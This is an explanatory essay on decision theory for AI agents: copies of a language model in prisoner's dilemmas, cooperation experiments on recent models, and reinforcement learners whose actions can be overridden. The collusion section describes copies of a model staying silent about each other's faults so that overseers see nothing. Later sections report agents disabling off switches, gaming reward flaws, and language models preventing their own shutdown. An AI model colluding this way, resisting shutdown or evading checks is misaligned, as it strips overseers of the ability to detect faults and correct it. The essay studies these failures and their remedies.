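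A model trained only on human text is probably closer to the agent with two experts, because that text contains few examples of a writer who is guessing and doesn't know it. It is safer to treat such a model's output as an intervention. Extensive training on the real results of its own actions gives a model examples of a blind chooser to learn from, so conditioning should become more accurate, as it did in Douglas and colleagues' padlock experiment.

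The developer can often help by telling the model what it can't see. In the two-hypothesis problem, that would set w close to zero before the first box is opened, so conditioning and intervening would give almost the same answer.

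## Copies of one AI system in a prisoner's dilemma

An agent that can predict itself can predict anything that works the same way, including a copy of itself. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are copies of one agent. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the other player in place of the predictor.

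### When conditioning favours cooperation

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, whichever choice that is. An agent that conditions on its action calculates

E(payoff | cooperate) = 2p

E(payoff | defect) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p is above 0.75. An agent that treats its action as an intervention keeps whatever probability q it already gave to the other player cooperating:

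E(payoff | do(cooperate)) = 2q

E(payoff | do(defect)) = 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever q is, so this agent defects at every p, even against a perfect copy.

The 0.75 threshold assumes that a match is equally likely after either choice. In general, conditioning favours cooperation when

P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect) > 1/2

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee this. Two unrelated agents that each defect 95% of the time will agree in about 90% of games, but the difference on the left is zero because neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

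The problem used to be a philosophical curiosity, because people rarely interact with copies of themselves. Developers now run teams of agents on one model, and agents with different owners often share a model too, because their owners all want one of the few best. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, add that even models from different companies tend to make similar errors and similar strategic choices. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models, left to themselves, consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

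### Same weights, separate draws

Two instances of a language model share their weights but usually sample their outputs independently, so they won't always act alike. Suppose an agent thinks its weights are equally likely to make it cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If it finds itself cooperating, the 90% rate becomes more likely, and it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.82. If it finds itself defecting, that probability is 0.18. The difference is 0.64, so conditioning on its own action favours cooperation.

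Now suppose the agent learns that its weights make it cooperate 10% of the time. The two draws are then independent given what it knows, so it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.10 whatever it does itself. Conditioning on its own action now favours defection. A better self-model can therefore remove the evidence that made cooperation attractive, much as smoking gives no further evidence to someone who already knows they have the urge to smoke.

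Comparing policies avoids this problem. If both copies cooperate with probability c, each expects

2c² + 3c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + c

which is highest when they always cooperate. But it matters whose policy the agent thinks it is choosing. Updateless causal theory and functional decision theory both take one box in Newcomb's problem, and here they disagree. An agent that intervenes on its own decision rule leaves the copy's rule as it was, so it defects. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats both rules as one mathematical function, so it cooperates. A developer doesn't need the notion of logical causation, because changing a shared file of weights physically changes both copies.

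Ordinary training can still miss the benefit. If one copy cooperates with probability c and the other with probability q, the first copy's expected reward is 1 + 2q − c. A policy-gradient method that credits each copy only with its own reward, and treats the other's behaviour as fixed, will estimate the benefit of raising c as −1, although the true benefit to each copy of raising both probabilities together is +1. Training each copy on the team's total reward would correct the sign, since cooperating lowers the cooperator's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

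### Similarity as shared information

Meulemans and colleagues call two agents functionally similar when their policies contain information about each other. From one agent's point of view, the other agent is part of the environment, so the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment:

I = Σ P(policy, environment) × log₂ [P(policy, environment) / (P(policy) × P(environment))]

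The sum runs over every combination the agent considers possible. Mutual information is zero if the agent can learn nothing about one from the other. Suppose the agent and the other player are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. If the two always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 75% of the time, it is 0.19 bits. Conditioning can therefore favour cooperation even when the mutual information is fairly low.

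Mutual information doesn't distinguish a player who always matches the agent's action from one who always does the opposite. Both share 1 bit with the agent, but with the second player, conditioning favours defection, because defecting is evidence that the other player will cooperate.

Agents can be similar because they come from the same process, as instances of one base model do, or because they separately found the same solution to a task. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with Solomonoff's prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions, always starts out believing in some similarity between agents. This is because a world with similar agents has a shorter description, since most of the first agent's description can be reused for the second.

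Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing another player with an unrelated policy of the same complexity takes another 1,000 bits, but describing a copy takes only an instruction to run the first program again, which might be 20 bits. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the hypothesis that the other player is a copy starts with far more weight than the hypothesis that it follows any particular unrelated policy.

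That guarantees positive mutual information, but it may be tiny. In the example, the copy's weight is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, because there are so many unrelated policies. The agent needs experience to raise that weight. Each time the other player matches the agent on a yes-or-no choice that an unrelated player would match half the time, the odds that it is a copy double. After 20 matches the odds are about even, and one more would be enough for conditioning to favour cooperation with a copy that doesn't act at random. The simplicity prior therefore gives agents a reason to look for similarity but little reason to cooperate with strangers.

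### Equilibrium without independent players

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues drop Nash's assumption that the others' strategies stay fixed when one player considers a change, since a similar agent that considers cooperating has evidence that its counterpart will too. They define two alternatives:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to everyone else's.
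- In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best response given the similarities that really exist.

Embedded Bayesian agents, which update on their own actions as well as their observations, provably end up close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

The first result doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a two-player version of the five-and-ten problem, two copies that always defect can each believe that cooperating wouldn't stop the other from defecting, and neither will ever test that belief.

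Kundu and colleagues propose a simpler equilibrium that uses a single number, b, the probability that the other player copies a change of strategy instead of sticking to the original plan. If both plan to defect, switching to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 2b instead of 1. If both plan to cooperate, switching to defection gives 3 − 2b instead of 2. So mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 0.5, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 0.5.

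This agrees with the 0.75 threshold, because a player who copies the agent half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match it 75% of the time. When b is 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players must choose whatever is best for everyone to do together. When b is between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues also accept that a causal decision theorist has no reason to adopt the concept, because it is based on treating the correlation between choices as a reason to act.

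Similar agents can also have a causal reason to cooperate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied players who submit policies instead of actions. Each policy receives a number measuring how much the two policies differ, and can be written to cooperate only if that number is low. Submitting a policy that defects raises the number, which causes the other policy to defect. Neither player has to treat an action as evidence, but both have to be able to trust the number.

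### Telling models how similar their opponent is

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models use such a number. They told each model to maximise its own points in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and varied that percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten samples at each step.

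| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defect | Go from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating, starting somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates at most 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Still defects at 100% |
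| GPT-4o | Chooses at random | Cooperates slightly more |

The models' written reasoning contains both ways of treating an action. GPT-5.4 mini reasons that defecting is better whatever the other agent does, and that an identical agent will notice this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the same argument at 100% similarity. At 80%, it sometimes calculates expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, using the conditional calculation above with p = 0.8. Qwen instead assumes that a player who doesn't copy it will defect, and arrives at a threshold of 50%.

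Concern for the other player doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. Another model classified the reasoning as focused on individual gain throughout, with hardly any appeals to the common good. The models also responded sensibly to the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and the reward for defecting alone from 3 to 6, the threshold for b fell to 0.2, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at around 50%.

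The models performed worse in the control conditions. Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how an agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored such scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt described the same score as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected.

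Most of these models can do the evidential calculation, but many don't check whether the similarity score they use in it is evidence of anything. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting. Even an honest score could mislead an agent. A Gemini agent that learns it agrees with GPT-5.4 mini on 90% of questions will probably cooperate and get nothing, because GPT-5.4 mini defects regardless of the score.

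### Measuring similarity

To get scores from real behaviour, Kundu and colleagues gave five of the models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. One measure was how often two models gave the same answer. For the other, a model read its opponent's answers and reasoning and estimated how similar the two of them were. The models then played each other, seeing only the score. Mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2, and the average payoffs were:

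| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from a model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Personality (TRAIT) | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas (Moral Choice) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Models rarely agreed on the expert questions, so the matching score was low and they defected. When they judged similarity for themselves, they considered each other similar on the same questions and mostly cooperated. Neither result is strong evidence about whether they are alike in the way that matters here. The models didn't give scores on the Newcomb-like problems much more weight than the others, although one would expect those problems to be the most informative because they directly involve this kind of choice.

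The rate of matching answers is also the wrong statistic in principle, because it can be high for two agents that nearly always defect. A better test would change one model's reasoning about a dilemma and measure how often the same change alters the other model's choice.

### Newcomb-like questions

The Newcomb-like problems come from a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. Some of its questions have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends, while others are about what the model itself would do. On questions about their own choices, more capable models tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

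The trend is interesting because developers don't usually set out to teach a decision theory. But it is limited evidence about how the models reason, because taking one box in Newcomb's problem fits functional and updateless theories as well as evidential theory, and a model may not act on the answer it gives in a philosophical discussion when points are at stake. Developers also can't use the trend to predict how a particular model will play against its copy, as the contrast between GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma shows.

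### Cooperation that comes from extortion

Agents can also learn to cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with similarity. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on a prisoner's dilemma that lasted 100 rounds. One of their two training methods, predictive policy improvement, comes from the theory of embedded Bayesian agents. A single model predicts actions, observations and rewards, and the agent chooses actions with probability

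π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(β × Q(h, a))

Here p is the model's forecast of the agent's next action given the history h, and Q is the reward the agent expects after action a. The agent estimates Q by using the model to simulate the rest of the game. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher expected reward over habitual ones. After each batch of games, the researchers retrained the model on the results, so it learned to predict the improved behaviour.

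Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent that followed a fixed random rule. The rule set one probability of cooperating on the first move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. Under these conditions they learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if the researchers revealed who the opponent was or if they trained only against another learning agent.

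Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion, an explanation they tested in stages. Agents trained against many opponents with fixed rules learned to work out an opponent's rule during a game and adapt to it. A new agent could exploit this adaptation by rewarding such an opponent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share of the points. When two of these extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

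This explanation is more convincing than the one based on similarity. The agents that trained only against another learner were presumably at least as similar to each other, yet they defected. A standard method that learns a policy without a joint model of itself and the world also produced cooperation with the mixed opponents. In a repeated game, cooperating now can cause the other player to cooperate later, so an agent that treats its actions as interventions has a good reason to cooperate.

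In a later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, many of the same researchers make the stronger claim that agents built on foundation models consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). They attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent infers from behaviour that its partner is like itself and then uses its own decision to predict the partner's.

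According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in that work learned about each other either by playing together or by seeing how each had played against the same third parties. The second arrangement is the better test because two agents that have never interacted before and won't meet again can't reward or punish each other, so extortion can't explain why they cooperate.

### Acting together without communicating

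Users often want copies to cooperate. When two people use copies of one assistant to negotiate a contract, both people lose if the copies waste effort on threats and bluffs. The copies can avoid this without a long history of dealing with each other or an enforceable agreement.

The same reasoning can work against users. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model check each other's work. Each starts with 2 points, gains 1 for reporting a fault in the other's work, and loses 2 if the other reports a fault in its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is cooperation. If the copies make the same choice more than 75% of the time, conditioning on one's own choice favours silence, while an agent that treats its choice as an intervention will always report. The copies don't need to exchange messages to stay silent together, so a developer who reads all their communications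 will find nothing suspicious.

Using a different model as the checker may help, but perhaps not much, given how similar the leading models are. A safer approach is to change the payoffs. If a report earns the reporter r and costs the other copy c, conditioning favours silence only when

P(other silent | I stay silent) − P(other silent | I report) > r / c

The left side can't exceed 1, so if r is greater than c, reporting is better even for perfect copies. A developer could also use a checker whose own work isn't reviewed by a copy, so that the checker has nothing to gain from mutual silence. Both remedies assume that the agents care about the rewards the developer set. A copy that wants its counterpart's misconduct to go undetected will stay silent anyway.

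Training agents to treat their actions as interventions wouldn't prevent all collusion either. Suppose each copy gets a payoff of 5 if both join a harmful plan, 0 if it joins alone, and 3 if it does nothing. An agent that treats its actions as interventions will join whenever it thinks the probability that its copy will join is above 0.6. If its self-model predicts that agents like itself join such plans, the agent can be confident enough to join, even if its own choice isn't evidence of what its copy will do.

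Kundu and colleagues warn about collusion against users and third parties, and about correlated failures. Copies that make the same mistake at the same time could do a lot of damage in financial markets, for instance, even if none of them intends to cooperate.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers can address copies directly in the guidance they use for training. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith note that Claude can run as many instances at once, and they ask it in several passages to take this into account. One reason they give for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement is that its errors can be "duplicated across conversations". They also want it to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, and to see itself as "one (perhaps many)" of the "many hands" that such seizures have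 traditionally needed.

The passage about many hands comes close to implying that Claude should treat its choice as one made by many copies. One instance's refusal achieves little if the person can open another conversation and ask again. The refusal matters because other instances will probably refuse too, which is a reason to judge it as a policy. The same reasoning applies to the passage about errors, because an unusual action that looks justified in one conversation may look equally justified, and be equally mistaken, in thousands of others.

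Thinking about copies makes Claude more cautious in both passages, but in the example of the two checkers it favoured silence. A model that learns to consider what would happen if every copy did the same also needs to consider whose interests the copies would serve.

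## An agent whose actions can be overridden

In the cases so far, the agent carried out whatever it finally chose to do, but many real learners can be overridden. An operator can stop a robot arm, and a safety filter can replace a dangerous command before it reaches the motors. The learner's records then include actions it didn't choose, and its developers have to decide whether it should treat the overrides as part of the world.

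Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and earns 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its task will average 0.5 outside and learn to stay in, which is not what its owners wanted.

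### Policy, chosen action and executed action

The chosen action is what the robot's policy selects on a given occasion, and the executed action is what the robot then does. Dawid likewise distinguished the treatment the hospital's doctors selected from the treatment a patient received.

"Treat my action as an intervention" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose the robot is outside, and that the supervisor also reads its policy each morning and locks up any robot that would always carry. The probability that it delivers a box is

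P(delivery | do(executed action = carry)) = 1

P(delivery | do(chosen action = carry)) = 0.5

P(delivery | do(policy = always carry)) = 0

If the agent models its decision as setting the executed action, its calculation leaves out the supervisor. If it models the decision as setting the chosen action, the supervisor can still replace that action when it rains. If it models the decision as setting its policy, the decision also changes what the supervisor reads in the morning, much as changing an agent's policy changed the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

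The distinction also affects what developers can learn from their records. Richardson and Robins point out that without a variable for the intended treatment, Dawid's approach can't express the effect of treatment on the people who would have received it. Likewise, developers can't tell from a log of executed actions alone what the supervisor's overrides achieved when the robot was about to carry a box. Dawid notes that the intended treatment is usually unobservable once someone has intervened, but a developer can record what the policy selected.

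### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action executed

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimate as if the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that does come next, even if the supervisor imposed it.

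To apply this to the warehouse, let going outside earn nothing by itself, and set γ to 1. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0. Both algorithms learn these two values correctly, because both record the executed action. They differ in the value they give to going outside in the first place:

| | Value of going outside | Value of sorting | Choice | True average reward |
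|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.6 | Goes outside | 0.5 |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 | Stays inside | 0.6 |

The Q-learner keeps the policy it would have had without a supervisor. The Sarsa learner abandons that policy once interruptions happen more than 40% of the time. If the interruptions stopped, the best average the Sarsa learner could get would rise from 0.6 to 1. Stopping them would therefore be worth up to 0.4 per trip to the Sarsa learner, but nothing to the Q-learner, which already expects 1.

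Sarsa estimates the expected reward under the regime F = supervised, and Q-learning under F = unsupervised, although all the data come from the supervised regime. Q-learning can use these data only if stability holds, meaning that a given executed action in a given state has the same results in both regimes.

Stability could easily fail in the warehouse. Suppose rain ruins the boxes, so that carrying one in the rain is worth −1, and the robot can't see the weather. The supervisor prevents every such trip, so the records show a reward of 1 each time the robot carried a box. Without the supervisor, carrying would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. By valuing carrying at 1 based on the records, the robot makes the same mistake as the hospital agent, with rain in place of severity. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs avoid this because the chance of an interruption depends only on what the agent has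 already done and observed.

They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as well as the best policy would if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa doesn't have it, but would if the agent computed its target by drawing the next action, a′, from its own policy instead of using the action the supervisor imposed.

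The proof of this guarantee requires stop commands to fail occasionally, because if interruptions always succeeded, the agent might never try some actions. In one schedule that meets this requirement, the command can fail with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is still 1% after 10,000 visits. A developer can make failures rarer, but the agent then explores less.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent related to AIXI. In any deterministic computable environment, the harm that interruptions do to its choices shrinks to zero on average. High intelligence alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in the same way.

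### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to almost any kind of override. They add one element to the usual model of reinforcement learning:

P_A(a | π, s)

Langlois and Everitt model overrides with a modified-action Markov decision process, which includes the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this probability equals π(a | s). Because it depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who reads the network's activations or checks how the agent would act in other states. It can also represent a damaged motor.

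What a learner does about overrides depends on the equation its algorithm solves. For Q-learning, that equation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward and E is an average over the possible next states. P_A appears nowhere in it, so its solution is the same with or without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches this solution if it keeps visiting every combination of state and action. The modified version of Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, reaches it too.

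Ordinary Sarsa (their "Empirical Sarsa") averages over the actions P_A produces in later steps. It allows for future overrides but ignores the possibility that the supervisor will replace the agent's current action. It sometimes has no stable solution. In their example, an override happens only if the policy is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best until the agent is certain to take it, and then another looks better.

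Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, without relying on assumptions about how actions lead to rewards. If the search succeeds, it finds the policy with the highest true reward, including the effects of every override.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its later actions are replaced by random ones.

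| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did the right thing in both. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following or a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

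In a third environment, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy before allowing it to act. The agent picks a simulated or a real task, and gets the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward pays 1 more in either case. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts its real attempt, which costs the agent 3. An honest policy that picks the real task would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs per algorithm, the results were:

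| Algorithm | Task picked | Where it exploits the flaw | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Only in reality | 2.7 |

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the worst scores may be the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This seems right during development, when someone can still correct the reward.

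They left policy-gradient methods for future work, apart from one experiment whose results aren't encouraging. In a simple bandit problem, the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies averaged 0.55, Q-learning −0.46 and the policy-gradient learner −0.54. The policy-gradient learner neither maximised reward nor acted as if there were no overrides.

### What the mistake costs

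A Q-learner in the warehouse plans as if it will deliver a box on every trip. Anyone who used its values as a forecast would expect 100 boxes from 100 trips and get about 50. Planning as if interruptions won't happen also keeps an agent from preparing for them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone interrupts at 2 a.m. every night. Ideally, it would leave its work in a safe state beforehand and not resist the interruption. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

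The whisky result shows that the same error occurs with failures that nobody intended. If a faulty motor stops the robot from carrying boxes half the time, and the log records only the movements it makes, Q-learning will keep sending it outside to earn an average of 0.5 when it could earn 0.6 by sorting.

A developer can fix this by choosing which action to record. Suppose the motor fails on one trip in five, independently of the rain. When the motor fails, the log should show the command, "carry", and the lack of a delivery. When the supervisor overrides the agent, the log should show the executed action, "return". Q-learning then values carrying at 0.8, which accounts for motor failures but not for overrides. This fix requires knowing why each action failed. Langlois and Everitt add that it works only when the replacement depends on the policy only through its choice in the current state.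 It can't represent a supervisor who considers how the policy behaves in other states.

Overrides also leave gaps in what the agent learns. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that when a supervisor takes over completely, a policy-gradient learner gets no training signal from that step. Its policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where people override it most, so the agent may be unsafe to leave unsupervised. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), frequent overrides in a simulated pole-balancing task made the learner's value estimates unstable and eventually stalled its progress.

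Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a related design for performing poorly. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. For each possible length, the agent collects as many coins as it can, but it doesn't try to make the run longer. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off with the money. Both treat something their choice affects as if it were fixed. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks between them at random averages about 50, and the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins.

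### An override is also evidence

Ignoring overrides discards information too, because people usually intervene for a reason. Many robot learners use this information. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward, and another method stores the human's corrections as training examples.

A learner penalised for takeovers can learn to avoid them without learning to do the task well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compared RLIF with a method called RIFT on a simulated landing task. Both learned to avoid takeovers, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land.

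Thorstad argues that a capable agent should treat a request to shut down as a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about the outcome would then want to stop, without needing false beliefs about itself. This is the idea behind the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what its human overseer wants. But as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the result assumes that the agent is already trying to satisfy the overseer's preferences, and getting an agent to do that is an unsolved problem. An agent without roughly the right goals would treat an override as an obstacle rather than as useful evidence.

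### Would a capable agent keep the mistake?

Langlois and Everitt end by suggesting that designers could blind agents to some features of their environment to make them easier to control. How long the agents would stay blind depends on where the mistake is.

Q-learning's mistake is in its update rule, so more data won't correct it, though more data can correct a learned self-model. If an embedded Bayesian agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe records executed actions as its own, and its hypotheses include a supervisor, it will learn to predict the overrides. Its developers could try to train it to believe that overrides never happen, but every override would contradict that belief.

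Experiments suggest that developers can implant false beliefs in language models, though not reliably. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on documents about a false fact could strengthen a model's belief in it even when the documents carried a warning that they were fake, but models that learned to pretend the documents were true did not adopt the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that developers can't assume a model really believes an inserted fact. These experiments don't test whether a model would keep a false belief about its own actions despite experience that contradicted it.

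A more promising approach is to keep the agent's beliefs accurate and put the inaccuracy only in its planner. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that learns a model of the real world, then builds a separate "planning world" in which pressing the stop button has no effect. The agent chooses the best action for the planning world and performs it in the real one, so it has no direct reason to protect itself from the button.

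An agent whose actions can be overridden can forecast a delivery rate of 0.5 in the regime F = supervised and still choose its action using the value of 1 in the regime F = unsupervised, without believing anything false.

Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button reduces its reward and try to remove it. Holtman replies that the objection confuses two agents, since only the one in the planning world maximises that reward. This reply is convincing for a system with a separate planner written by its designers, but less convincing for a language model, because training shapes its forecasts and choices together and nobody has specified a boundary between them.

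Holtman also accepts that indirect incentives remain, because controlling the button may help the agent achieve something else in the planning world. Random exploration and errors in the learned model could also cause failures. Holtman therefore treats the method as one layer of protection among several.

Developers could also undo the blindness through selection. If they train many Q-learners with different settings and keep whichever earns the most reward under supervision, they are searching over whole policies, as evolution strategies do. That search favours agents that adapt to the supervisor, even though Q-learning gives no single learner an incentive to do so.

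Q-learning ignores a shutdown only if the shutdown works by replacing the agent's action. If shutdown instead puts the agent in a state with no further reward, the agent will learn to avoid it like any other bad outcome. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves the related result that no single reward signal can make an agent that maximises it meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction across a class of environments that includes shutdown and reward tampering.

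*Corrigibility Transformation* therefore changes the agent's goal instead of its self-model. It criticises an earlier method for requiring a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. Its own transformation works even when the agent knows it exists. For a model that can read about its own supervision, this seems safer than relying on the model's ignorance.

Clear instructions may already reduce an agent's resistance to being overridden. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that their next step in a series of maths problems would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models often prevented it. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate of prevention fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three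 leading models by explaining how to comply. As Thorstad notes, none of these tests involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about an agent with strong reasons to continue.
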